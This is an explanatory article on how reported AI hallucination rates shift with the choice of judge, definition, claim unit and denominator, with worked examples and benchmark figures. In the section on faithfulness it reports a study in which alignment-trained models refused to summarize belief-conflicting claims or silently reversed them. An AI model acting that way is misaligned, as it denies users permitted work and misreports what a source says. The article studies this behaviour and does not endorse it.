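# How reported AI hallucination rates depend on the judge and the definition

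## How a hallucination rate is produced

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Some of what it writes is false or made up but reads as fluently as the rest, and researchers call such text a hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's answers, sentences or claims that a judge marks as hallucinated. The judge may be a person, a formula or another model. Developers quote these rates when they release models, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

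A hallucination rate depends on the test as well as the model, and tests differ even in what they count as a hallucination. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) note that the field has no agreed operational definition. They define hallucination as any incoherent, incorrect or unverified statement that the model makes without hedging. A survey of conference papers in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness.

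### From a document to a percentage

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model hallucinates when it summarizes local news. The tester first chooses the documents, and one of them is this item:

> Harwick council closed the town's river bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. The bridge is the oldest in the county. Repairs will take six weeks.

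The choice of questions alone can change a hallucination rate substantially. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had three small open models answer 300 questions from three public question sets, and one annotator labelled all 900 answers by the same rule. The hallucination rate was 72.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, 30.3% on TriviaQA, which contains short factual questions, and 30.6% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

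Next the tester writes a prompt and collects the outputs. Vectara, a retrieval-software company that runs a public hallucination leaderboard, asks every model for "a concise and factual summary" of a passage. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a Google test called FACTS Grounding, whose prompts tell the model to use the supplied document and nothing else. Small settings matter too: Valjakka and colleagues capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens (word pieces), so some broke off mid-text, and the annotator labelled them as they stood. For the Harwick item, the model returns:

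Harwick has closed its river bridge after inspectors found cracks in three supports. Repairs will take six weeks. The bridge, built in 1931, is the oldest in the county.

The tester must now decide whether to count the whole summary, its two sentences, or the separate claims inside them. A natural reading gives five claims, but another reader might count the cracks and the number of cracked supports separately and get six. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that how an evaluation extracts claims is itself a design decision.

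The next step is to choose a criterion, the rule for what counts as a hallucination. Two are in wide use. Faithfulness means that the source supports everything in the output. Factual correctness means that the output contains no false claims about the world, regardless of what is in the source. Suppose the Harwick bridge does date from 1931, but the reporter got its rank wrong because a neighbouring town has an older bridge. The two criteria then sort the five claims differently.

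| Claim in the summary | In the article | In the world | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick has closed its river bridge | supported | true | pass | pass |
| The bridge is the oldest in the county | supported | false | pass | flag |
| Inspectors found cracks in three supports | contradicted | false | flag | flag |
| The bridge dates from 1931 | absent | true | flag | pass |
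| Repairs will take six weeks | supported | true | pass | pass |

A judge assigns these labels, and the tester then converts them into a percentage. Both criteria give a claim-level rate of 40%, but from different pairs of claims, so the same rate can come from different labels. If the tester flags only contradicted claims, the rate falls to 20%. If the tester counts sentences instead of claims, the rate is 100% under faithfulness (both sentences) and 50% under factual correctness (one of the two). If the tester counts the whole summary as one unit, it is hallucinated under either criterion.

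Published tests vary in these ways. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts both unsupported and contradicted claims. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) reports only contradictions when it checks a text against the patient's notes, and calculates the share within each text before averaging across texts. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) scores a supported claim 0, an unverifiable one 0.5 and a refuted one 1. A plain average of those scores over the Harwick claims would be 0.3. The denominator also varies, most visibly when a model declines to answer. Vectara and *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) leave such cases out of their rates, while Cheng and colleagues count evasive answers as inaccurate.

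### Faithfulness and factual correctness

A well-known real example similar to the 1931 claim comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered a candidate's selection for the London mayoral election without giving the year. A model's summary and the journalist's published summary both added the correct year, 2016, but both had hallucinated by the faithfulness criterion because the year was not in the article.

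Counting everything the source doesn't support as a hallucination can produce absurd-looking rates. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 BBC articles and had three annotators check each summary against its article. They found unsupported material in 76.9% of the journalists' own summaries, against 73.1% for the best of four automatic systems. The journalists knew things that were not in the article, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that those additions were true, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the journalists made things up more often than a 2020 summarizer did.

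However, few of the machine's additions proved to be true. Annotators checked the unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and web searches and found that only 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful but factual. Not counting these as hallucinations would lower its rate from 73.1% to 65.3%. The gap between the two criteria therefore depends on how often the added information is true. It was small for the systems of 2020 and is probably larger for models with more factual knowledge.

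When an article contains a false statement, a summarizer that repeats it is faithful but factually incorrect, and silently correcting it would make the summary unfaithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues argue in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) that a summarizer should report a controversial claim as written, and that software extracting clinical notes should keep a patient's reported symptoms even when they conflict with medical knowledge.

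To test whether models summarise a claim less faithfully when it conflicts with what they believe, Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. They then asked 22 model versions for summaries. Every model with alignment training was less faithful to the conflicting version, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported the conflicting claim faithfully in 66.7% of cases. Some of the failures were open refusals, and others were summaries that reversed the claim without saying so. Many of these reversals would pass a judge of factual correctness but fail a judge of faithfulness. Zahraei and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for invented content and call this behaviour unfaithfulness, so by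 their definition it would not count towards a hallucination rate.

Testers who want to measure only faithfulness to the input have to tell the judge to ignore real-world facts. The judge's prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) includes instructions to treat every input statement as true, even nonsense, and never to penalize implausibility. The benchmark *FaithEval* likewise includes passages that contradict common knowledge, and its title gives the example of a moon made of marshmallows.

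Without such an instruction, reasonable people can give the same answer opposite labels. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summarization might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general question answering might not. They argue that every definition of hallucination relies on a reference "world" and a rule for settling conflicts between sources, though both usually go unstated.

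### How different judges reach a label

The oldest automatic judges count shared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common in the same order, allowing gaps. It then combines the sequence's share of each text into a score between 0 and 1. The faulty Harwick clause, "inspectors found cracks in three supports", has six words, and the article's "inspectors found cracks in two of its supports" has eight. They share five words in order, which gives a score of 0.71. The tester sets a threshold and flags any text that scores below it. No usual threshold would catch this error, because the one wrong word barely affects the count.

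Word overlap can also cause a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination. Question-answering tests often compare a model's answer with a very short reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "Paris, the capital of France", the score is 0.33. Valjakka and colleagues list published studies that set the threshold at 0.3 and others that set it at 0.5, so this answer would pass in some and count as a hallucination in others. BERTScore, a relative of ROUGE, compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym can earn credit, but it also produces a similarity score for which somebody has to choose a threshold.

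*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a language-model judge with human labels on 200 answers. ROUGE, with a threshold of 0.3, had high precision (most of what it flagged was hallucinated) but missed many hallucinations. The language-model judge caught far more. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so they probably disagree less often in ordinary use.

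An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another, instead of counting shared words. Developers train it on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The tester gives the model the source and the output, and the model returns a probability. Maynez and colleagues found that these scores had a moderate correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the best word-overlap score. An entailment model also checks the output only against the text it receives, so if every claim needs support, it will flag the 1931 date whether or not the date is right.

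A trained detector is usually an entailment model trained further on examples that people have labelled for factual consistency. Vectara built the first version of its detector, HHEM, this way. It takes a source and an output and returns a score from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent). The suggested threshold is 0.5, which Vectara has kept in its tests of the newer HHEM-2.3. In the sample scores published with the first version, the detector catches the kind of one-word swap that ROUGE misses. When the source has a boy skateboarding on a red bridge and the output makes the bridge blue, the score is 0.0002. But the threshold is arbitrary, and moving it can change the result. When a man who "walks into a bar and buys a drink" becomes a bloke who "swigs alcohol at a pub", the score is 0.61, which passes at 0.5 but would fail at 0.7.

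Detectors can also flag answers that are not hallucinations. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that between 36% and 57% of the Lynx detector's flags were correct. Many of the rest were refusals or incomplete answers. The developers therefore had GPT-5 classify every flagged answer and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions towards the hallucination rate.

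GPT-5 served there as an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model that receives the source or reference, the output and written instructions, and returns a label. The instructions define what counts as a hallucination. One prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested includes any claim the reference does not support or contradicts. Another includes only contradictions and specific false details, with the note that absence from the reference is not contradiction. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) ends its guidelines with "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful", so every borderline sentence counts as hallucinated. Because models tend to favour their own outputs, Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges from different companies.

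Human annotators also follow instructions. Valjakka and colleagues had annotators read the question, pick out the specific claims in the answer, compare them with the reference, and use Wikipedia or a web search when they could not judge a claim from the reference. Their rules count "Paris, founded in 1887" as a hallucination but not "I am not sure". When there are several annotators, the tester also needs a rule for combining their judgments. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Requiring only two of the three to agree would have produced the same rates or higher ones.

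### Checking one judge against another

The simplest check on a set of labels is to have a second judge repeat the work and see how often the two agree. When hallucinations are rare, raw agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. Both flag the same 5, both clear the same 85, and each flags 5 more that the other clears. They agree on 90% of the answers, but each flags only 10%. Two people who each flagged 10% of the answers at random would both flag an answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both clear it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

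Cohen's kappa removes the luck. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula works for any pair of labellers; *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) applies it to two automatic ones. The base rate strongly affects kappa. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers (90.3%), almost exactly as in the invented example, and their kappa was 0.81. Hallucinations were far more common in that material than in the example, so chance alone would have produced agreement on only about half of the answers.

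If the tester treats one set of labels as the truth, usually the human one, they can calculate other statistics. Sensitivity is the share of true hallucinations that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and random guessing scores 50% on average.

Cheng and colleagues chose the judges for FACTS Grounding by testing candidates on 320 answers that people had already labelled. The published scores imply that people labelled 68 of them ungrounded, meaning that the answer contained at least one claim that the document did not support. The table shows what this implies for two of the candidates and for a hypothetical judge that never flags anything.

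| Judge | Raw accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Resulting hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 79% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, older prompt | 81% | 15% | 99% | 57% | 4% |
| GPT-5, newer prompt | 72% | 68% | 73% | 70% | 36% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the candidate judges, and GPT-5 was less accurate than accepting every answer as grounded would have been. But Gemini 1.5 Pro detected only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers, while GPT-5 detected 46. Cheng and colleagues ranked the candidates by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, and they chose GPT-5 with the newer prompt as one of their two judges.

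The last column matters most to anyone reading a leaderboard. For the same 320 answers, the human labels give a hallucination rate of 21%, while the two model judges give 4% and 36%. Producing a rate involves choosing a judge, but also the material, the prompt, the unit, the criterion and the denominator. Which of these choices change the rate, and by how much?

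## Where definitions draw the line between supported, inferred, unsupported and contradicted claims

A claim may appear outright in a source, follow from it, be absent from it or conflict with it. Most definitions of hallucination include claims that conflict with the source and exclude those that appear in it, but they differ on claims that follow from the source or are absent from it. In one set of 2,044 summary sentences, the hallucination rate is about 3% if only contradictions count and about 37% if everything except a restatement of the source counts.

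### Two formal criteria

Valjakka and colleagues wrote faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas, which they later turned into competing instructions for LLM judges. Let *R* be the reference answers that come with a question. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives enough evidence for claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* means that it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim. An answer is a hallucination:

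- under faithfulness, if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊭ *c*;
- under factual correctness, if it contains any claim *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

Faithfulness and factual correctness give the same result for a correct answer with nothing added, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ when the added detail is true, like the 1931 date in the Harwick summary. If the reference for the colour of a clear sky is "Blue", the answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails under faithfulness and passes under factual correctness.

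The factual criterion still depends on the reference. If the reference is wrong and the model corrects it, the answer contradicts *R* and counts as a hallucination under both formulas. In the Harwick example, a summary that correctly denied that the bridge was the county's oldest would fail both tests. This version of factual correctness is more lenient than faithfulness only about claims that add to the reference.

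True additions are very common when references are short. Valjakka and colleagues had an entailment model apply the faithfulness rule literally to their 900 answers. It flagged about 96% of them, while the human annotator, who judged factual correctness, flagged 45%. The model flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the annotator considered sound. Some of this gap probably comes from the set-up, because the model compared each answer with the reference alone, without the question, and a one-word reference entails very little.

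### Seven classes of sentence

When the source is a whole document, the difficulty becomes deciding how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* that annotation guidelines rarely specify this. Their main example is an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who in 1963 became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and in 1986 collected his sixth. A model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The summary is right, because Masters champions receive a green jacket, but a reader who doesn't follow golf couldn't confirm it from the article alone. Annotators might therefore disagree about whether to flag the sentence.

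Ding and colleagues' benchmark, VeriGray, puts such sentences in a separate class. It contains 412 summaries by older and newer models, and annotators assigned every sentence to one of seven classes. In the table, *D* is the document and *E* is knowledge of the outside world.

| Class | Rule | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* implies the sentence and has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it | A restatement of when and where the opening of a jet's flight recorder took place | 61% |
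| Implicitly supported | *D* implies the sentence, but not in equivalent terms | "Not the first time" a championship went to a city without bidding; the article mentions a case from 2007 | 13% |
| Out-dependent | *D* implies the sentence only in combination with *E* | Nicklaus has won the Masters six times | 9% |
| Fabricated | *D* does not contradict the sentence, but *D* and *E* together do not imply it | A golfer tied a record with two holes-in-one; the record in the article was five in a day by all players | 12% |
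| Contradicting | *D* implies that the sentence is false | A fighter is making his eighth title defence; in the article, his opponent is | about 3% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings put the sentence in different classes | A factory moved because of "protests in 2007"; the year could date the protests or the move | under 1% |
| No fact | The sentence has no factual content | "Would you like to learn more?" | the rest |

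The hallucination rate in this table depends on which categories a tester counts. Counting only contradictions gives a rate of about 3%, or some 60 sentences. Adding the fabricated sentences gives about 15%, the share that Ding and colleagues call unfaithful. Adding the out-dependent sentences gives about 24%, which is the rate if everything must follow from the document alone. Adding the implicitly supported sentences gives about 37%, or some 760 sentences.

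The factual criterion of Valjakka and colleagues would give a rate between 3% and 15%. It flags contradictions and accepts true additions, but it flags a fabricated sentence only if the annotator can establish that a specific detail is false. VeriGray's "fabricated" label means only that the annotators found no support for the sentence.

GPT-5's rate depends especially heavily on the definition. About 6% of its sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, two classes that Ding and colleagues group as "not sure". Counting those as well would raise its rate to about 22%.

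The ranking of models is more stable than the rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of unfaithful sentences, at 3%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest, at 32%. No model had a larger "not sure" share than GPT-5, so counting those sentences too can't raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate above GPT-5's or put Qwen3-8B's below it. Counting them does reduce the ratio of Qwen3-8B's rate to GPT-5's, from more than five to at most about two.

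### Where general knowledge begins

VeriGray's rules still leave annotators some discretion. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from *E*, on the grounds that every document presupposes it, but it isn't obvious where knowledge of language ends. Knowing that "H₂O" means water is knowing what a phrase stands for, and so is knowing that "a green jacket" means a Masters title.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the H₂O case as a source of ambiguity. The researchers examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supports it. They found at least 9.1% of the items ambiguous, even though they had already removed many statements that no one could verify. In a fifth of the ambiguous items, the main problem was knowledge that the document didn't supply. In one, the label depended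 on whether the annotator knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Incomplete or indirect documents caused more than a third of the ambiguity, and vague wording caused 30%. Another tenth came from questions about numbers, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a statement that gives 1,000.

By this count, outside knowledge was the main problem in slightly under 2% of all items, far below the 9% of VeriGray sentences that are out-dependent. The first figure is a minimum, because Seo and colleagues inspected only items where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the original label. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, MiniCheck, a small trained detector, fell from second place to fifth in the ranking of judges.

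Some guidelines allow outside knowledge if it is common enough. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) presents a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. Its annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the picture shows a generic tropical beach, but not "This is a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Getting from the tower to Paris takes outside knowledge, just as getting from the jacket to the Masters does, but more people know about the tower.

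### Unsupported claims that may be true

Many commercial systems use retrieval-augmented generation: software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. For this setting, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, adopted a stricter line than VeriGray's. They collected 17,790 responses from six models, which had answered questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from data records and summarized news. Human annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans (stretches of text) and sorted them into four types:

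- **Evident conflict.** An article reports that most of 500 injured people travelled to hospital by road, and the model has a team airlift them.
- **Subtle conflict.** The model changes a "disparaging" trademark into a "disqualified" one.
- **Evident baseless information.** A restaurant's record lists takeout, and the model adds delivery.
- **Subtle baseless information.** A recipe calls for onions, and the model writes "cooked onions".

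The onion example shows how strict the annotation was. The annotators' definition of subtle baseless information includes inferred details, even ones based on common norms. Yet when Niu and colleagues wrote a prompt for LLM judges to find the same hallucinations, they defined baseless information as material "not substantiated by or inferred from" the source. Read literally, the prompt exempts some inferences that the annotators had to mark. The judge prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) allows inferences more explicitly, counting a claim as grounded if it is a reasonable inference or combines several statements in the document, even if no single sentence contains it.

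Niu and colleagues also counted unsupported claims that might be true, such as a local police officer's name that did not appear in the article. But they gave these spans an extra tag, "implicit true", so that users with other needs could leave them out. The tag covers 1,928 spans, or 13.5% of the total. It covers 29% of the spans in question answering, 10% in the business descriptions and 8% in news summaries, so leaving them out would lower the hallucination count proportionally most in question answering.

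Another tag covers missing data. Some fields in the business records were empty, and models often took an empty field to mean "no", writing, for example, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues counted this as baseless information. That decision had little effect on most models, but these cases make up 209 of GPT-4's 354 hallucinated spans in this task, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384.

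Whether readings of empty database fields count as hallucinations also determines which of the two models looks better. As published, GPT-4 has 0.27 hallucinated spans per hundred words in this task and GPT-3.5 has 0.18. If those readings didn't count, GPT-4's figure would fall to roughly 0.11 and GPT-3.5's to roughly 0.15.

### Naming the reference world

Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who reports a hallucination should first declare what they are comparing the output with. Their definition has three parts. The reference world is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a document, a database or the state of a game. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy determines which source prevails when sources disagree. Given these, every claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is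 false.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The system retrieves a document that describes Freedonia as fictional and without a capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in the country. Under a policy that puts retrieved documents first, the claim about the capital is false, and the claim about the population is unknown because no document confirms or contradicts it.

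Unknown claims are not hallucinations under this definition, but a tester can still apply strict faithfulness, which Liu and colleagues want the definition to cover, by choosing a suitable reference world. In another example, about a summary of a company's earnings, they stipulate that the article is a "complete and authoritative" description of events. If "complete" is meant literally, nothing relevant happened beyond what is in the article, so any event that the summary adds is false. Without that stipulation, the added event would be unknown. Choosing which source to trust therefore does not settle whether claims missing from it count as false.

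How unverifiable claims are counted can change a hallucination rate considerably. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports on 85,022 claims that groups of models made while answering questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. Of these, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable for lack of evidence. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if unverifiable claims count as sound, 6.7% if they are left out, and 9.1% if they count as hallucinations.

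Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's input or with its training data, and they treat inconsistency with the facts as a separate problem. By their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training is wrong but not hallucinating. They therefore regard TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, as a test of factual accuracy rather than hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues, however, used questions from the same set and counted false answers as hallucinations.

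Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. They generated 5,000 short questions from its pages. In practice, an answer's label for these questions depends on whether it agrees with Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves several decisions to the tester. General question answering has no complete reference world, so they suggest a limited and dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They also acknowledge that the policy for handling conflicts between sources may be subjective. The scheme can't determine whether the summary of the Nicklaus article was faithful, but it would require the tester to state whether the reference world was the article alone or the article plus general knowledge.

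Definitions also need a rule for hedged claims. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as different claims. Ding and colleagues told their LLM judges to accept a sentence that is less certain than the document but not one that is more certain. The *RankJudge* prompt lists hedges among the things to ignore. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

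### Should outside knowledge count against a model?

Some developers want a source-only rule so that they can measure how well a model works from a document, separately from what it learned in training. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of Google's test, which has 1,719 prompts based on documents from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Responses may not use outside knowledge, even when it conflicts with the document. But claims that "do not require grounding" are exempt, so the judge must still decide which claims those are.

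The case for a strict definition is most convincing for medical claims about a particular patient. *MedBench v5* (2026) describes a clinical benchmark that gives the model facts about a case and counts every factual claim that those facts do not support, such as invented allergies, medications and previous diagnoses. A model cannot work out a patient's allergies from general knowledge, and guessing is unsafe even when the guess is right. The benchmark also tracks whether the model then uses an invented fact as a premise in its diagnosis. The case is weaker for general medical knowledge. If a model adds that penicillin is an antibiotic, the statement is missing from the patient's record, but a doctor can easily check it. The benchmark's formula makes no exception for such statements, though its examples are all about patients.

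*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, separates an answer's correctness from its groundedness, meaning its relationship to the sources it cites. A tool may retrieve an irrelevant case, still give the right answer and cite the case as support. A lawyer who relied on that citation could be misled even though the answer was correct. This is a good reason to count false attributions, but it doesn't obviously extend to unattributed additions. How far it extends depends on whether readers assume that everything in a summary comes from the source. Many probably do, since a summary is meant to convey its source's content.

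A source-only rule is also easier to audit because anyone with the document can check a label. Ding and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, had to search the web and cite a reliable page for each out-dependent sentence. But a source-only rule still requires some judgment, because annotators have to decide what a document implies, and 13% of the VeriGray sentences were supported only implicitly. Most of the ambiguity Seo and colleagues found also had causes other than outside knowledge.

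Niu and colleagues give a more empirical reason for strictness, which is that models often get details wrong when they rely on memory, partly because the memory is out of date. Their data support this for the models of 2023, since annotators tagged only 13.5% of the hallucinated spans as possibly true. The VeriGray figures support it less. Among sentences that the document neither supported nor contradicted, excluding the few ambiguous ones, about 9 in 21 proved true with outside knowledge. For GPT-5, "not sure" sentences outnumbered unfaithful ones by more than two to one. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different units and different tests of truth. Still, it suggests that a larger share of the statements a strict rule flags are true now than in 2023, and that the rule has to be justified more by the needs of the task than by the unreliability of the models.

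Those who would allow common knowledge argue that readers value it, but the evidence for this is thin. The FaithBench benchmark has a "benign" label for hallucinations that a reader would find acceptable or welcome, but the label reflects annotators' opinions and doesn't measure whether an addition helped anyone. The BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined provide indirect support, since journalists had added material to more than three quarters of them. However, journalists are accountable for what they write, which gives readers a reason to trust their additions that doesn't apply to a model's.

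A better-supported objection is that strict rules penalize true statements. The entailment model that flagged 468 of 499 sound answers is an extreme case. But those answers were to general questions, and the answering model never saw the reference used to mark them. Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to such tests and accept that faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries and retrieval systems. The summarizing models in VeriGray had instructions to stick to the passage, so the one that added a correct detail about the Masters golf tournament departed from its instructions.

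The model's instructions therefore settle many cases. If the prompt restricts the model to a document, an outside fact is a fault even if it is true. If the prompt is an open question, a claim's absence from a short reference is weak evidence against it. Many real requests fall in between. Someone who simply asks for a summary may be happy to read that Nicklaus won the Masters but unhappy to find a date that the model supplied from memory. For these cases, a separate label such as "out-dependent" or "implicit true" is more useful than a stricter or looser rule, because readers can then calculate the rate that suits their purpose. This requires extra annotation, since someone has to check whether each unsupported claim is true.

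## What is counted and what it is divided by

Two testers can agree on the label of every claim and still publish very different hallucination rates. One may report the share of claims that are wrong, and the other the share of answers that contain a wrong claim. They may also differ in how they handle questions the model declined to answer and answers the judge couldn't decide on.

### Claims and whole answers

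Suppose that each claim a model makes has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer with *n* claims is free of errors only if every claim in it is right, so the share of answers with at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ.

For answers of 5 claims this comes to 14%, for 20 claims 46%, and for 50 claims 78%. The claim-level rate is 3% throughout.

Response-level rates therefore penalize longer answers. A model that makes 8 claims per answer and gets 4% of them wrong has an error in 28% of its answers. That is a much lower rate than the 20-claim model's, even though a larger share of its claims are wrong.

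Real errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people at the start of a biography will probably get much of the rest wrong too. When errors cluster, the same number of errors affects fewer answers. If 3% of claims are wrong and every answer has 20 claims, the response-level rate could be anything from 3% (the errors fill some answers completely) to 60% (no answer has more than one). Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

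In 2025 OpenAI published both kinds of rate for four models, measured on ChatGPT production traffic with web browsing enabled. Its response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
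| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

A slightly smaller share of o3's claims than GPT-4o's were wrong, but a larger share of its responses contained a major error. Response length may be part of the reason, since the figures imply about 8.8 claims per response for o3 and 7.8 for GPT-4o. The differences between these two models are small, though, and the two GPT-5 models did better on both measures.

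The apparent size of an improvement also depends on whether hallucinations are measured per claim or per response. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the rate per claim fell by 26% and the rate per response fell by 44%. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the two rates fell by 65% and 78%, respectively.

All four response-level rates are far below what independent errors would produce. GPT-4o made roughly 7.8 claims per response and got 12.9% of them wrong. If those errors were independent, about two thirds of its responses would contain at least one, but OpenAI reported 20.6%. The rate would be lower if errors clustered in the same responses, or if minor errors were left out of the count. The published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

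Other tests make no allowance for minor errors. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. In one of its two datasets, HalluTruthQA, annotators labelled a whole response as hallucinated if it contained even one incorrect or unsupported claim, such as a wrong verse number, even when the main conclusion was right.

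### Splitting, merging and dropping claims

A claim-level rate also depends on how readers divide the text into claims, even when they agree about every fact. The Harwick summary had five claims, two of which failed the faithfulness test, for a rate of 40%. A reader who separates the existence of the cracks from the number of cracked supports gets six claims. Only the number is wrong, so two claims still fail and the rate falls to 33%. A reader who treats "built in 1931" and "the oldest in the county" as one claim gets four claims, two of them faulty, for a rate of 50%.

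Splitting responses into smaller claims usually lowers the hallucination rate, because an error often affects only one detail and the rest of the sentence adds true claims to the total. It doesn't change a rate calculated per response.

Dropping claims that the source can't settle changes both the numerator and the denominator. Without the 1931 date, one of the four remaining Harwick claims is wrong, or 25%, compared with 20% if the date stays in and counts as sound. A response-level rate can change more abruptly. If the summary had given the right number of cracked supports, the date would have been its only fault, and dropping it would have left the summary with no errors.

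Testers then have to choose how to combine results across answers. Suppose a model writes one answer with 2 claims, one of which is wrong, and another with 18 claims, all correct. Pooling the claims gives a rate of 5%, while calculating a rate for each answer and averaging the two gives 25%.

Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, has models read case documents and write legal memos and similar work for 120 tasks. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one LLM judge lists assertions that look false, and a second judge upholds each one, dismisses it or merges it with another. If a memo repeats a wrong deadline in five places, merging could reduce five hallucinations to one. The second judge also dismisses anything outside the test's scope, which covers contradictions of the case documents and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in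 them. Citations to case law and statutes are out of scope, so a memo that misstates a statute isn't flagged for it.

Artificial Analysis reports the average number of hallucinations per task. It doesn't divide by the number of claims, so a longer memo has more chances to add to the total. The average excludes tasks that a model abandons. Those tasks score zero on the test's headline measure, as does any task with even one material hallucination. A model that gave up on the hardest tasks might therefore improve its hallucination average while lowering its headline score.

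### Dividing by the questions a model did not get right

Artificial Analysis uses a more unusual denominator in its test of factual recall, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models have no web access and are told to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts each answer into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which the reference answer gives as 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it isn't certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

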